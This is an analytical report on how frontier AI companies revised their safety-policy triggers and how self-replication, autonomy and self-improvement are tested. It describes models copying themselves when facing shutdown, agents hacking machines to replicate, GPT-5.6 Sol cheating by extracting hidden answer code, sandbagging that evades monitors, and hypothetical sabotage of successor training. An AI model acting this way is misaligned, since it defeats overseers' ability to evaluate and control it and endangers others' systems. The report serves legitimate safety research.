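While Congress debates federal triggers, AI companies have been revising their own. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all named self-replication in their first policies, but none of them now treats it as enough to trigger safeguards by itself. Automated AI research is now their main trigger for AI that acts on its own. The companies have also added and removed other capabilities, sometimes without explaining why.

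### The changes, version by version

Anthropic includes a log of changes at the end of its policy. Version 3.4, from July 2026, was still current in early December. OpenAI explained its 2025 changes in the framework itself. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists the changes in its latest version but gives only dates for earlier ones.

| Company | Version | Change to the named capabilities | Reason the company gave |
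|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.0, October 2024 | Replication becomes a checkpoint that prompts more testing; automated AI research becomes a threshold | Replication at the level first chosen doesn't need ASL-3 safeguards; automated research could advance AI faster than anyone can assess the risks |
| Anthropic | 2.1, March 2025 | Adds help for state weapons programmes; splits automated research into two thresholds | To clarify which capabilities need more than ASL-3 safeguards |
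| Anthropic | 3.0, February 2026 | Adds sabotage by AI systems | Heavily used models could manipulate how their successors are trained and tested |
| Anthropic | 3.0, February 2026 | Removes nuclear and radiological weapons; drops cyberattack from a watch list | None |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Splits up "model autonomy": self-improvement becomes a trigger, while replication and long-range autonomy go on a research list | Self-improvement is a distinct risk with its own tests; accounts of harm from the other two are not mature enough |
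| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Moves nuclear and radiological weapons to the research list | Nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Drops persuasion | It doesn't fit the criteria, and many of the problems need solutions across society |
| Google DeepMind | By December 2025 | Drops the autonomy level, which covered replication | None in the change history |
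| Google DeepMind | 3.0, September 2025 | Adds harmful manipulation | To put its research on manipulation by AI into practice |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, April 2026 | Merges misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developer didn't intend) with AI research | None |

Anthropic kept a form of its replication test as a checkpoint in the May 2025 version of its policy. A model reached the checkpoint if it could do a wide range of software engineering tasks about as long as those in the 2023 policy. Such a model might be approaching automated research, or another capability such as autonomous replication. But the checkpoint now carried a weaker obligation. Instead of stopping training until ASL-3 security was in place, Anthropic would "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" that standard, report on its progress and start fuller tests.

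### Applying OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tests for "tracked" capabilities at each major release and prepares safeguards against them. A capability is tracked only if it creates a risk that meets all five criteria OpenAI adopted in 2025, partly under the influence of Meta's policy. OpenAI did not publish how it judged the excluded capabilities on each criterion, but the definitions are clear enough to apply to self-replication and persuasion.

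| Criterion | Autonomous replication | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible causal path to severe harm | Doubtful, if the copies can't use hacking or weapons skills | Doubtful, because the path runs through many people's choices |
| Measurable by tests that track the harm | Partly; testers can check the component skills but not long-term survival | Partly; testers can measure changes of opinion, but not the disaster that might follow |
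| Severe | Possible, depending on what the copies do | Possible, for example by helping to start a war |
| Net new, at that scale or cost or for that attacker | Yes; older computer worms spread by themselves but couldn't do paid work to rent computers | Arguable; propaganda is old, but personal conversations with millions of people were never cheap |
| Immediate or irreversible | Yes, once copies appear faster than people can delete them | Mostly no; opinions usually change slowly, and opponents can reply |

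Replication looks doubtful on the first criterion largely because OpenAI's definition requires the model to cause severe harm "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". If a model breaks into well-defended servers to copy itself, OpenAI can treat the danger as cyberattack. This avoids counting one danger twice, but it leaves few ways for replication itself to cause severe harm. The remaining case is a model that rents computers, earns money, resists shutdown and causes thousands of deaths without any serious hacking or weapons skills.

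OpenAI applied its criteria less strictly to self-improvement than to replication. It called the risk of self-improvement "plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable", but described the harm as the hard-to-predict consequences of a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities. Faster research causes harm only if someone misuses the resulting models or loses control of them. OpenAI accepted this indirect path to harm for self-improvement and could have accepted one for replication, so the criteria leave much to judgment.

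Google DeepMind added persuasion to its framework five months after OpenAI dropped it. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a level for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Yet Google DeepMind agrees that this kind of harm would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself. It treats these as reasons to avoid very costly security, while under OpenAI's fifth criterion they are reasons not to track the capability at all. Anthropic left persuasion out of its May 2025 commitments because it thought the capability was not yet understood well enough.

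### Better accounts of how harm would occur

The companies mostly say they changed the triggers because they now understand the dangers better. If that is true, the policies should describe how the new triggers could lead to harm more specifically than they did for the old ones, and the companies should have written down some of their reasoning before the change.

Anthropic acknowledged that it had chosen replication as a trigger to "establish some threshold while we developed a better sense of potential threats". In May 2025, while explaining a minor change to its security standard, it wrote that the danger at its first automated-research threshold generally came from AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, rather than from theft of the model. Nine months later, Anthropic gave sabotage its own threshold.

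Suppose a developer relies on a model to write training code and to check whether the next model is safe. The model could plant a flaw that gives its successor a bad goal, then alter the test results that would have revealed it. The successor might be running in thousands of companies before anyone noticed. Unlike a general fear of models spreading copies of themselves, this scenario shows where a developer should put safeguards, such as a second reviewer for training code.

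The sabotage threshold depends partly on how a model is used. Anthropic labels the relevant column "Capability or usage threshold". A model meets the condition only if people rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, so the same model would not meet it in a sealed laboratory with no important work to do.

Google DeepMind made similar changes. Flynn and colleagues expected developers to build models that accelerate AI research into their own development process, where the models might act without direction. The company therefore extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of such models. In April 2026 it added a lower level for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches this level when Google DeepMind can't rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control. OpenAI's research list includes deliberately doing badly on tests ("sandbagging")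 and undermining safeguards.

All three companies have thus shifted their attention from a model that escapes and copies itself to one that works against them while still on their own computers. The use of the word "autonomy" has changed accordingly. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the chapter on misaligned systems is called "Autonomy threat model 1".

The companies' agreement is weaker evidence because they did not reach it independently. OpenAI credited Anthropic and Meta with ideas in its 2025 framework, and Anthropic consulted other companies through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Because the companies share ideas, a mistake by one could spread to the rest.

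They also disagree about nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI put these on its research list, partly because the necessary material is hard to obtain. Google DeepMind still includes them in its weapons threshold, and Anthropic removed them. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, note that Anthropic did not explain the removal and suggest that it may now consider these risks unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. That is plausible for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. It would be an odd view of nuclear weapons, though Anthropic may think that AI adds little when the hardest part is getting the material.

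Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic removed its references to cyberattack, which had been on a watch list without a formal threshold. Anthropic had committed to regular assessments to help it decide on a threshold later, so a reader might have expected to learn the result. Anthropic could have concluded that defenders would benefit as much as attackers, a possibility it had raised in the earlier version. But about six months after the removal, OpenAI announced that one of its models might have reached the company's most serious threshold for cyberattack.

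Google DeepMind's merger of the misalignment and AI research risks is less puzzling, although the company did not explain it. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, another GovAI researcher says the company merged them "presumably because the two risks have similar threat models" and need similar safeguards. This is probably right, since a model that does the company's research has more opportunities to undermine it.

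### Ease of testing

If companies had mainly wanted capabilities that were easy to test, they would have kept replication and avoided automated research. A replication test can use a fixed list of tasks, as Anthropic's did in 2023. Anthropic has revised its automated-research threshold four times, in March 2025 and in February, April and July 2026. In the last revision, it conceded that the start of dramatic self-improvement had "proven difficult to operationalize", meaning hard to define in measurable terms.

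The other additions are no easier to test. Google DeepMind calls its manipulation level exploratory and the research behind it "nascent". The GovAI review of version 3.1 called the definition of the stealth level "notably vague" and said it was unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it.

The difficulty of testing does explain some decisions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the tracked categories as established areas with "mature evaluations". Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a category this excludes, though OpenAI never suggested that a nuclear explosion would be less serious than the harms it tracks. Much of the information needed to build a working bomb is classified, so a company that asked a model for a missing design step might be unable to tell whether the answer was right, and could ask only certain physicists to check it.

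Developers also have an advantage in testing automated AI research, even though they have trouble defining it. Google DeepMind doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort than it does into using its models for AI research, whereas criminals may get more out of a model than a weapons test reveals. The company can therefore use its own rate of progress as evidence, along with formal tests. Anthropic chose to assess automated AI research before research in energy or robotics, partly because it was "more tractable to assess". This helps explain why Anthropic started with AI research rather than another kind, but not why research replaced replication.

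### Models close to a costly threshold

A sceptic would expect companies to loosen a threshold just before one of their models crosses it, and the best example is Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026. On 10 February, Anthropic said it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached the lower of its two automated-research thresholds. On 24 February it dropped that threshold. According to Williams and Freund, the single threshold that replaced it was the company's earlier working definition of the higher one.

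According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic had also argued that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because that could require very costly safeguards or even a pause. The criticism is candid, but it also supports the sceptic, since raising the threshold removed the same problem.

Dropping the lower threshold may not have saved Anthropic much money. Crossing it would have required ASL-3 security and a written case that the risks from misaligned models were acceptable. Anthropic already had the security, and it had begun publishing sabotage reports that covered much of the same material as the written case. The expensive requirement was at the higher threshold, where Anthropic had promised security against theft by governments. The 2026 version made this a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promised to meet it alone.

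A wish to cut costs also doesn't easily explain why Anthropic added sabotage in the same version, since the new threshold applies most readily to models that AI companies already use. However, the threshold requires less of Anthropic than the old written case did. The company must describe the risk and its monitoring in regular reports. It expects, but does not guarantee, that it will be able to argue that its systems will not carry out catastrophic sabotage.

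The 2024 change to replication also loosened an obligation, but Anthropic's change log doesn't include test scores showing how close its models were to the threshold at the time. Without those scores, readers can't tell whether the company discovered that its threshold was too low or just wanted a higher one.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 fits the sceptic's prediction less well. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI said that one of its models had recently been involved in a security incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and that early evidence suggested its upcoming Astra model might meet the critical threshold for cyberattack. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that these two warnings led OpenAI to rewrite its framework.

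In April 2025 OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a critical level. It had not done so by 1 September 2026, when *Path to Astra* declared that Astra met the critical cyber threshold and still cited the 2025 framework. A company trying to escape the threshold would have changed it first. The immediate changes that Constantin describes were also stricter, including monitoring that adds about 20% to computing needs. But the sceptic will have a better case if the rewritten framework sets a higher bar for "critical".

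Google DeepMind mostly added levels in 2025 and 2026 and recommended stronger security for its misuse thresholds. These changes gave the company more to do, so they are hard to explain as an attempt to reduce its burden. Its removal of the autonomy level might have been such an attempt, but the change history isn't detailed enough to tell.

### New authors

The largest change came before the companies began revising their policies. In 2006, Outsights and Ipsos MORI asked whether robots that reproduced might claim housing, and in 2017 members of the European Parliament considered whether robots might pay for damage. These were natural questions for futurists and legislators, who think about citizenship and liability. AI company staff have to decide whether to release a model next month, so they ask what harm it could help someone cause and which safeguards would prevent it.

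Documents written at about the same time by different groups name different capabilities to some extent, as we would expect if the choice depends on who writes them. The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 made unapproved replication a red line. Anthropic downgraded replication in October 2024, and OpenAI did so in April 2025. But later in 2025 the EU's code of practice asked developers to consider it, and the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines gave it as an example that September. Legislators don't always include it, and it isn't among the traits reported from the Sanders-Casar bill.

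Cost may again explain part of the difference between the groups. Scientists can add self-replication to a statement at no expense to themselves, while a developer that makes it a threshold may have to spend a great deal on security or delay a product. The difference could also reflect knowledge, because developers see more of what their models can do.

Developers put replication into the first versions of their policies and later took it out, so a change of authors cannot explain those revisions. But who wrote the policies helps explain how they define automated research. Google DeepMind's highest threshold is a model that can do the work of "any team of researchers at Google" focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. Anthropic compares its models with its own research scientists and engineers. A manager at either company can easily picture this test, but a regulator would have trouble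 applying it without knowing what those employees do.

### Reasons and motives

Published reasons can't establish why a company made a change. A company that had honestly concluded that low-level replication was harmless would give much the same explanation as one that wanted to avoid paying for security. Both motives could also exist in one company, where a safety researcher might propose a revision because the old test was poor and an executive might approve it because the test was expensive.

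The timing is also limited evidence of Anthropic's motives. Although the two-week gap between its admission and its new policy looks suspicious, a comprehensive rewrite probably took longer than that to prepare. The difficulty of applying the old threshold could have been both a good reason for the rewrite and a convenient one. Drafts, minutes of the board's discussion and the latest test scores would help to show which considerations mattered most.

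Companies could make later revisions easier to judge by publishing a reason for each capability they remove and an estimate of how close their best model is to each threshold they change. OpenAI explained why it removed nuclear weapons in a single paragraph.

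## Whether self-replication and autonomy can be tested

Anthropic and OpenAI both downgraded replication as a trigger, although it looks easier to test than automated research, which took its place. Evaluators can simply check whether a second copy is running at the end of a replication test. By late 2026, several groups had seen models complete the whole process on test machines. But nobody had shown a model earning enough to cover its costs on the open internet while people tried to remove it, the ability that had made replication seem dangerous.

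### Scoring the steps separately

Testers assess autonomous replication by building a harmless version of each step and scoring it separately. The steps are getting hold of the model's own files, obtaining computers, starting a working copy and keeping it running. Releasing a model to see whether it completes all of them would be the most realistic test, but if the model succeeded, the test would cause the accident that testers want to prevent.

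Testers also learn more from separate scores while models are weak. If a model fails the whole task in all 100 attempts, testers don't learn how close it came. If separate scores show that it can rent a server but can't set up a copy of itself there, they know which ability to watch in the next model.

It is harder to judge the whole ability from those scores. Suppose a model completes each of the four steps 80% of the time, and success at one step doesn't affect the next. With one try at each step, its chance of completing all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. With three tries at each step, the chance is about 97%. A simple average can mislead even more, since a model that scores 90% on three steps and zero on the fourth averages 68% but can't replicate at all. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) combines sub-task success rates into one estimate of self-replication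 ability, and any such estimate depends on assumptions about retries and how the steps fit together.

The first tests were easy to interpret because the models did badly. In METR's pilot study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), four simple agents attempted 12 tasks related to acquiring resources, copying themselves and adapting to surprises, and completed only the easiest. METR still could not rule out that near-future agents would be able to replicate. It was also unclear how hard the tasks should be. *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, sketched a danger threshold and asked readers whether its tasks would trigger too early or too late.

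In 2024 OpenAI reported that GPT-4o had completed some steps of its replication tasks but had never finished a whole one in 100 trials.

### The Fudan dispute

In December 2024, four computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two AI systems could already copy themselves. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, each connected to software that let it run commands on a computer. The researchers told each system to copy itself without telling it how. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine. In one failed trial, a system responded to a suspected conflict between two programs by shutting down the one running its own model.

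The same group followed this in March 2025 with *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, in which 11 of 32 systems replicated themselves. One of the successful models, with about 14 billion parameters, was small enough to run on a personal computer.

These systems could make running copies of themselves without human help. That meets the literal definition of self-replication, so they crossed any red line defined only by that ability. But the researchers had removed most of the obstacles an escaping model would face.

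| Step | What the Fudan systems had to do |
|---|---|
| Obtain computers or money | Use a machine they already had access to |
| Obtain their own files | Find them in or near the folder where they started |
| Run a copy | Install and start the programs, and fix whatever went wrong |
| Persist | Keep the copy running until the check, with nobody trying to remove it |

Running the copy was the only serious challenge. A company's IT staff do much the same whenever they add a server, and a programmer could automate it with a short script. The Fudan models' achievement was to work out the procedure themselves. Air, Volkov and colleagues also note in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) that this earlier work gave the agent access to its target.

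The Beijing red line applies to copying without people's explicit approval, but the Fudan researchers had told their systems to copy themselves. OpenAI's critical threshold at the time required a model to survive and replicate "in the wild" at a profit. The Fudan systems didn't have to earn anything or survive outside the laboratory.

Pan and colleagues at Fudan have a good argument against the developers. OpenAI and Google had reported that stronger models could complete only a few replication sub-tasks, yet weaker models completed Fudan's whole task. The Fudan team changed the software around the model so that it planned three steps ahead and listed what it still lacked. They published that software and complained that OpenAI and Google had not described theirs in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. Because the tasks differed, the comparison doesn't prove that the companies underestimated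 their models, but it should have made them less confident.

The group's shutdown experiments came closer to the feared scenario. In 2024, the researchers added code that told the system to copy itself if someone tried to switch it off, so the plan to escape came from them. In 2025, they reported cases in which a system working on something else noticed a planned shutdown and copied itself without being told to. Such a copy would violate the Beijing red line even on a machine the system already controlled. These cases are evidence of a tendency to replicate, but they provide little evidence about whether the system could get past real security.

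Much of the dispute comes from the wording of the red line. A better version would prohibit a system from obtaining a computer that nobody gave it and continuing to run there after people try to remove it. The Fudan systems would not have crossed that line, and testing for it is much harder.

### What RepliBench measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench in 2025 to test the harder parts of self-replication that the Fudan study had left out. Its 20 groups of tasks include passing banks' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups when it had ten tries at each task. As with Anthropic's one-in-ten rule, allowing that many tries makes a high score easier to reach.

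In December 2025 AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models were best at obtaining money and computers, but struggled to set up a copy on new machines and keep access to it.

That seems to contradict Fudan's results, since its systems were good at setting up copies. The two groups probably set different tasks under similar names. Fudan's systems worked on a machine that the researchers had prepared, and a model can copy itself there without being able to install itself on an unfamiliar machine. If a policy names only "replication" as a trigger, two competent testers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

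The tasks are simplified, and a real escape would require a model to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. AISI considered this unlikely for the models of the time and had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

### Testing the whole chain in 2026

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the steps together. They put an agent on one computer and told it to break into a second, copy a model there and start it. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. Models often refused, and Palisade left those runs out of its success rates. The last column below counts refusals as failures.

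| Model | Whose files it copied | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 27% |

Leaving out refusals measures ability better, because a determined user could reword the request or remove the training that makes an open model refuse. The last column is closer to what someone would get by simply asking.

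The increase from 6% to 81% in nine months is striking, but the Claude and GPT models installed a copy of Qwen rather than of themselves, because they had no access to their own weights. The test did not cover whether Opus 4.6 could steal its weights from Anthropic, which it would have had to do before copying itself.

The targets were also easy, with one planted weakness each and no defences. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) notes that real networks often have monitoring and tools to block attacks. Palisade also supplied target machines with the powerful processors the models needed. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* puts one model's file at about 119 gigabytes, so a network's owner would have a fair chance of noticing the transfer.

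Palisade's results also show why scores for separate steps can mislead. One Qwen model gained full control of the target in 81% of runs but produced a working copy in only 13%. Qwen3.6-27B gained control in only 58% of runs but produced a working copy in 33%. For Qwen3.5-122B, the biggest drop in success came when the agent that had broken in handed over to a second agent, which often failed to find the model's files. A test that starts each step afresh would not detect that failure.

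Palisade then checked whether the copies could make further copies. Starting from saved copies of earlier successes, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs against a second target and 6% against a third. With one attempt at each target, its chance of getting through all three would be 0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06, or about one in a thousand. A real worm could keep trying, but at 9% each copy would need about 11 attempts on average to produce one more, so the population would grow only if copies could find that many weak targets before someone deleted them. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread through three rented machines in under three hours after a single instruction, starting in Canada and reaching the United States, Finland and India.

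The newsletter Import AI (2026) described another self-spreading agent, which completed the full attack about 37% of the time. The agent ran open models on the machines it took over, so its operator didn't have to pay to run them.

In October 2026 Anthropic asked whether a model could spread without data-centre hardware. In one of two experiments described by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second, according to Saxton (2026) in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. At that speed, an agent that needed to write 20,000 tokens to plan and carry out an attack would take about 14 hours.

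In the other experiment, a worm had to spread through eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open model, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models completed individual steps but couldn't combine them. With only five trials, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to over 99%. A different model ran on the television boxes, so Anthropic had not yet shown one model both spreading and running on the boxes. It expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

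The software executive Gregory Kurtzer complained that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". Anthropic's software started the agents, their instructions were to spread, and the target machines required no login. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also mentions the missing security steps. Anthropic called the results an upper bound and said it did not yet have "a full rogue replicator".

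Kurtzer is right about the missing logins, which make the test a poor guide to how far a worm would get in practice. The objection about instructions matters if the worry is that a model will escape on its own initiative. It matters less for criminal use, because a criminal would also start the worm and tell it to spread. Removing obstacles is a sensible way to test a weak model, because one that fails even then is unlikely to succeed against real defences. Once models pass, testers have to put the obstacles back to find out whether the models could overcome real defences.

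Computer security is the easiest obstacle to restore. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that its models could find weaknesses but couldn't complete attacks on well-defended targets without help. OpenAI's Astra met the company's critical threshold for cyberattack by September, so the models' inability to complete such attacks may not protect anyone for long. Testing persistence would require a closed network where a skilled team tries to find and delete the copies, over weeks if necessary. None of the 2026 experiments included such a team.

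### The length of task a model can finish

Autonomy is broader than replication, and METR measures it by the difficulty of the tasks a model can finish. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete in half of its attempts, measured by the time a skilled person would need.

METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. A model then attempts each of more than 100 tasks six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is:

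*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)*

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one.

A model with a two-hour horizon has, on average, an even chance of completing tasks that take people two hours. This doesn't mean that it can work alone for two hours, because agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

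The time-horizon measure suits triggers better than most, because it lets different testers measure autonomy in the same unit. METR has also used it as indirect evidence about replication. In late 2025 METR estimated a horizon of two hours and 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and judged that the model was unlikely to pose a risk of "rogue replication". That inference is reasonable when the horizon is short, since a model that often fails at an afternoon's work would struggle to support itself for months. A long horizon is weaker evidence of danger, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas an escaped model would face people trying to stop it.

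In May 2026 METR warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate how long a task a model can complete, testers need tasks that it fails as well as tasks it passes, and the strongest models now fail too few. Microsoft's autonomy level refers to tasks that would take a person several days, which is longer than METR can measure well.

### Eleven hours or 270

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on what it did with such attempts:

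| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the highest estimate is nearly seven working weeks. The upper end of the range in the middle row is more than five working years. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

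None of the treatments is clearly right. A model that finds the answer to a ten-hour programming task in ten minutes has not shown that it can do ten hours of programming, so counting the attempt as a success exaggerates its ability. Counting the attempt as a failure could understate its ability, because the model might have been able to do the work honestly. Discarding the attempt avoids both mistakes, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

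How to score cheating also depends on the trigger. An employer who wants reliable software should count it as failure. Someone worried about a model escaping should be more interested in the cheating, because finding a flaw in a test environment takes some of the same skill as breaking out of one. METR could score cheating as a separate ability instead of including it in the time horizon.

A regulator with a threshold of several working days could not tell with confidence from this test whether a model had crossed it. The lowest estimate is about a day and a half of work, while the others are well above the threshold. Even under METR's usual rule, the confidence interval runs from less than a day to a full working week.

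METR still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about self-improvement. OpenAI's summary of the model's risk ratings lists cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement, but not autonomy or replication, so even a clear result from METR would not have triggered anything under those two headings.

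### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects it is being tested could sandbag, deliberately doing badly so that its developer applies weaker safeguards. That would spoil a test of whether the model can replicate. The model could also behave better than usual, which would spoil a test of whether it attempts to replicate.

For AISI's 2025 report, researchers searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. They found no model reasoning openly about sandbagging, although a few identified the test and behaved differently. Models could sandbag when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. The search could miss a model that sandbagged without writing down its reasons, and AISI's detection methods were less accurate on a larger model and a more complex task.

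GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, which OpenAI let METR read, showed substantial awareness of the test environment. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model cheated so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a later model appears to misbehave much less, METR might worry more, because the model may have learned to hide what it does. A good result is therefore hard to use, since the model could be either safer or better at evading monitors.

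A model can also be dangerous when it mistakes the real world for a test. In one set of evaluations, Anthropic told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open. The models attacked real systems as if they were part of the exercise, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

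Testers can check for sandbagging by comparing a replication test with ordinary work that needs the same skills. If a model sets up servers for paying customers every day but can't install a copy of itself, it is probably holding back. This check works much less well for persistence than for installing a copy, because few customers ask a model to keep running on a computer after its owner has tried to delete it.

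## Whether self-improvement can be tested

A test of self-improvement has no end point as clear as a second running copy of the model. The companies' thresholds describe how a model changes the speed or cost of AI research, but these also depend on a company's staff, its computers and the supply of good ideas. By late 2026, models could beat experts at some parts of AI research, but no test showed how much this would speed up AI progress overall. In November, OpenAI had to decide without such a test whether one of its models had crossed a threshold, and it decided that the model had.

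### The current thresholds

| Threshold | A model reaches it if |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | It helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | It is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or new generations of models arrive in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | People have used it to develop AI, and AI progress has become substantially faster than in the past |
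| Google DeepMind, automation | It can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | It could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automated research |

Some of these conditions depend on what a model can do, and others depend on what has already happened. A model can't reach Google DeepMind's acceleration level until someone has used it, so no test can show whether a new model meets that level before the company starts using it. Anthropic's condition about doubled progress also covers a doubling that the company only expects, so the company could act on a forecast.

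Google DeepMind recommends the third level of a security scale from the research organisation RAND for acceleration, and the fourth level for automation. It reasons that acceleration would come from many models built into the company's working methods, so a thief who took only the weights would get less of the benefit. A model that could replace a whole research team would be worth much more to the thief.

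The difference in cost may matter only briefly. If a company spends $200 million a year on research staff and a model could do their work for $800 million, the model meets Anthropic's condition but not Google DeepMind's. But if the cost of using a model for research fell as fast as the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, about 13-fold a year by Epoch AI's estimate, a fivefold gap would close in under eight months.

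To apply its High level, OpenAI would have to estimate how much its 2024 researchers would have gained from assistants they never had, and then judge whether the model helps as much. The gain could vary widely between researchers, since a good assistant might double the output of someone who spends all day fixing code but do little for someone who is stuck for an idea.

### Doubled output and doubled progress

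Anthropic's second condition looks easier to measure, and a footnote gives an example. A normal year might bring three times as much computing power and methods that use it three times as efficiently, for a 9-fold "effective scaleup". Doubled progress means fitting two such years into one. Because the gains multiply, the result is an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

According to the footnote, doubling researchers' productivity need not have this effect. Suppose AI doubles every researcher's output and methods therefore improve twice as fast, by 3 × 3 = 9 times in a year instead of 3. Computing power still grows only threefold, because researchers don't build data centres. The combined gain is 27-fold, or one and a half normal years of progress. Methods might also improve less than twice as fast, because researchers would have to wait for the same computers to test their extra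 ideas.

| What happens in the year | Computing power | Methods | Total | Normal years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 |
| Output doubles, methods improve 1.5 times as fast | 3× | 5.2× | 16× | 1.25 |
| Output doubles, methods improve twice as fast | 3× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
| Methods improve three times as fast | 3× | 27× | 81× | 2 |
| The company buys far more computers | 27× | 3× | 81× | 2 |

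The last two rows have the same total, but AI contributed nothing in the last one. Anthropic excludes that case by requiring that automation could plausibly account for much of the doubling. Someone therefore has to work out how much of the year's progress came from AI and how much from spending.

The earlier, looser wording in version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress into one, and readers asked whether that meant progress in AI's abilities or in researchers' productivity. In April 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it meant AI's abilities. Measuring researchers' productivity instead would have set a much lower threshold, as the table shows.

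### Giving a model research tasks

Companies have three sources of evidence about these thresholds: tests on research tasks, the judgement of their staff, and how fast their models are improving. OpenAI has published the most detail on its tasks. It used five tests for GPT-5.6 in July 2026.

| Test | Task | Result for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | Solve 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days | Better than GPT-5.5, but solved only some of the hard ones |
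| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware | Strong |
| NanoGPT | Cut the time it takes to train a small language model on one processor | Much better than GPT-5.5 |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small open model's score on a chosen benchmark within five hours | Better than GPT-5.5, but often relied on a few strategies |
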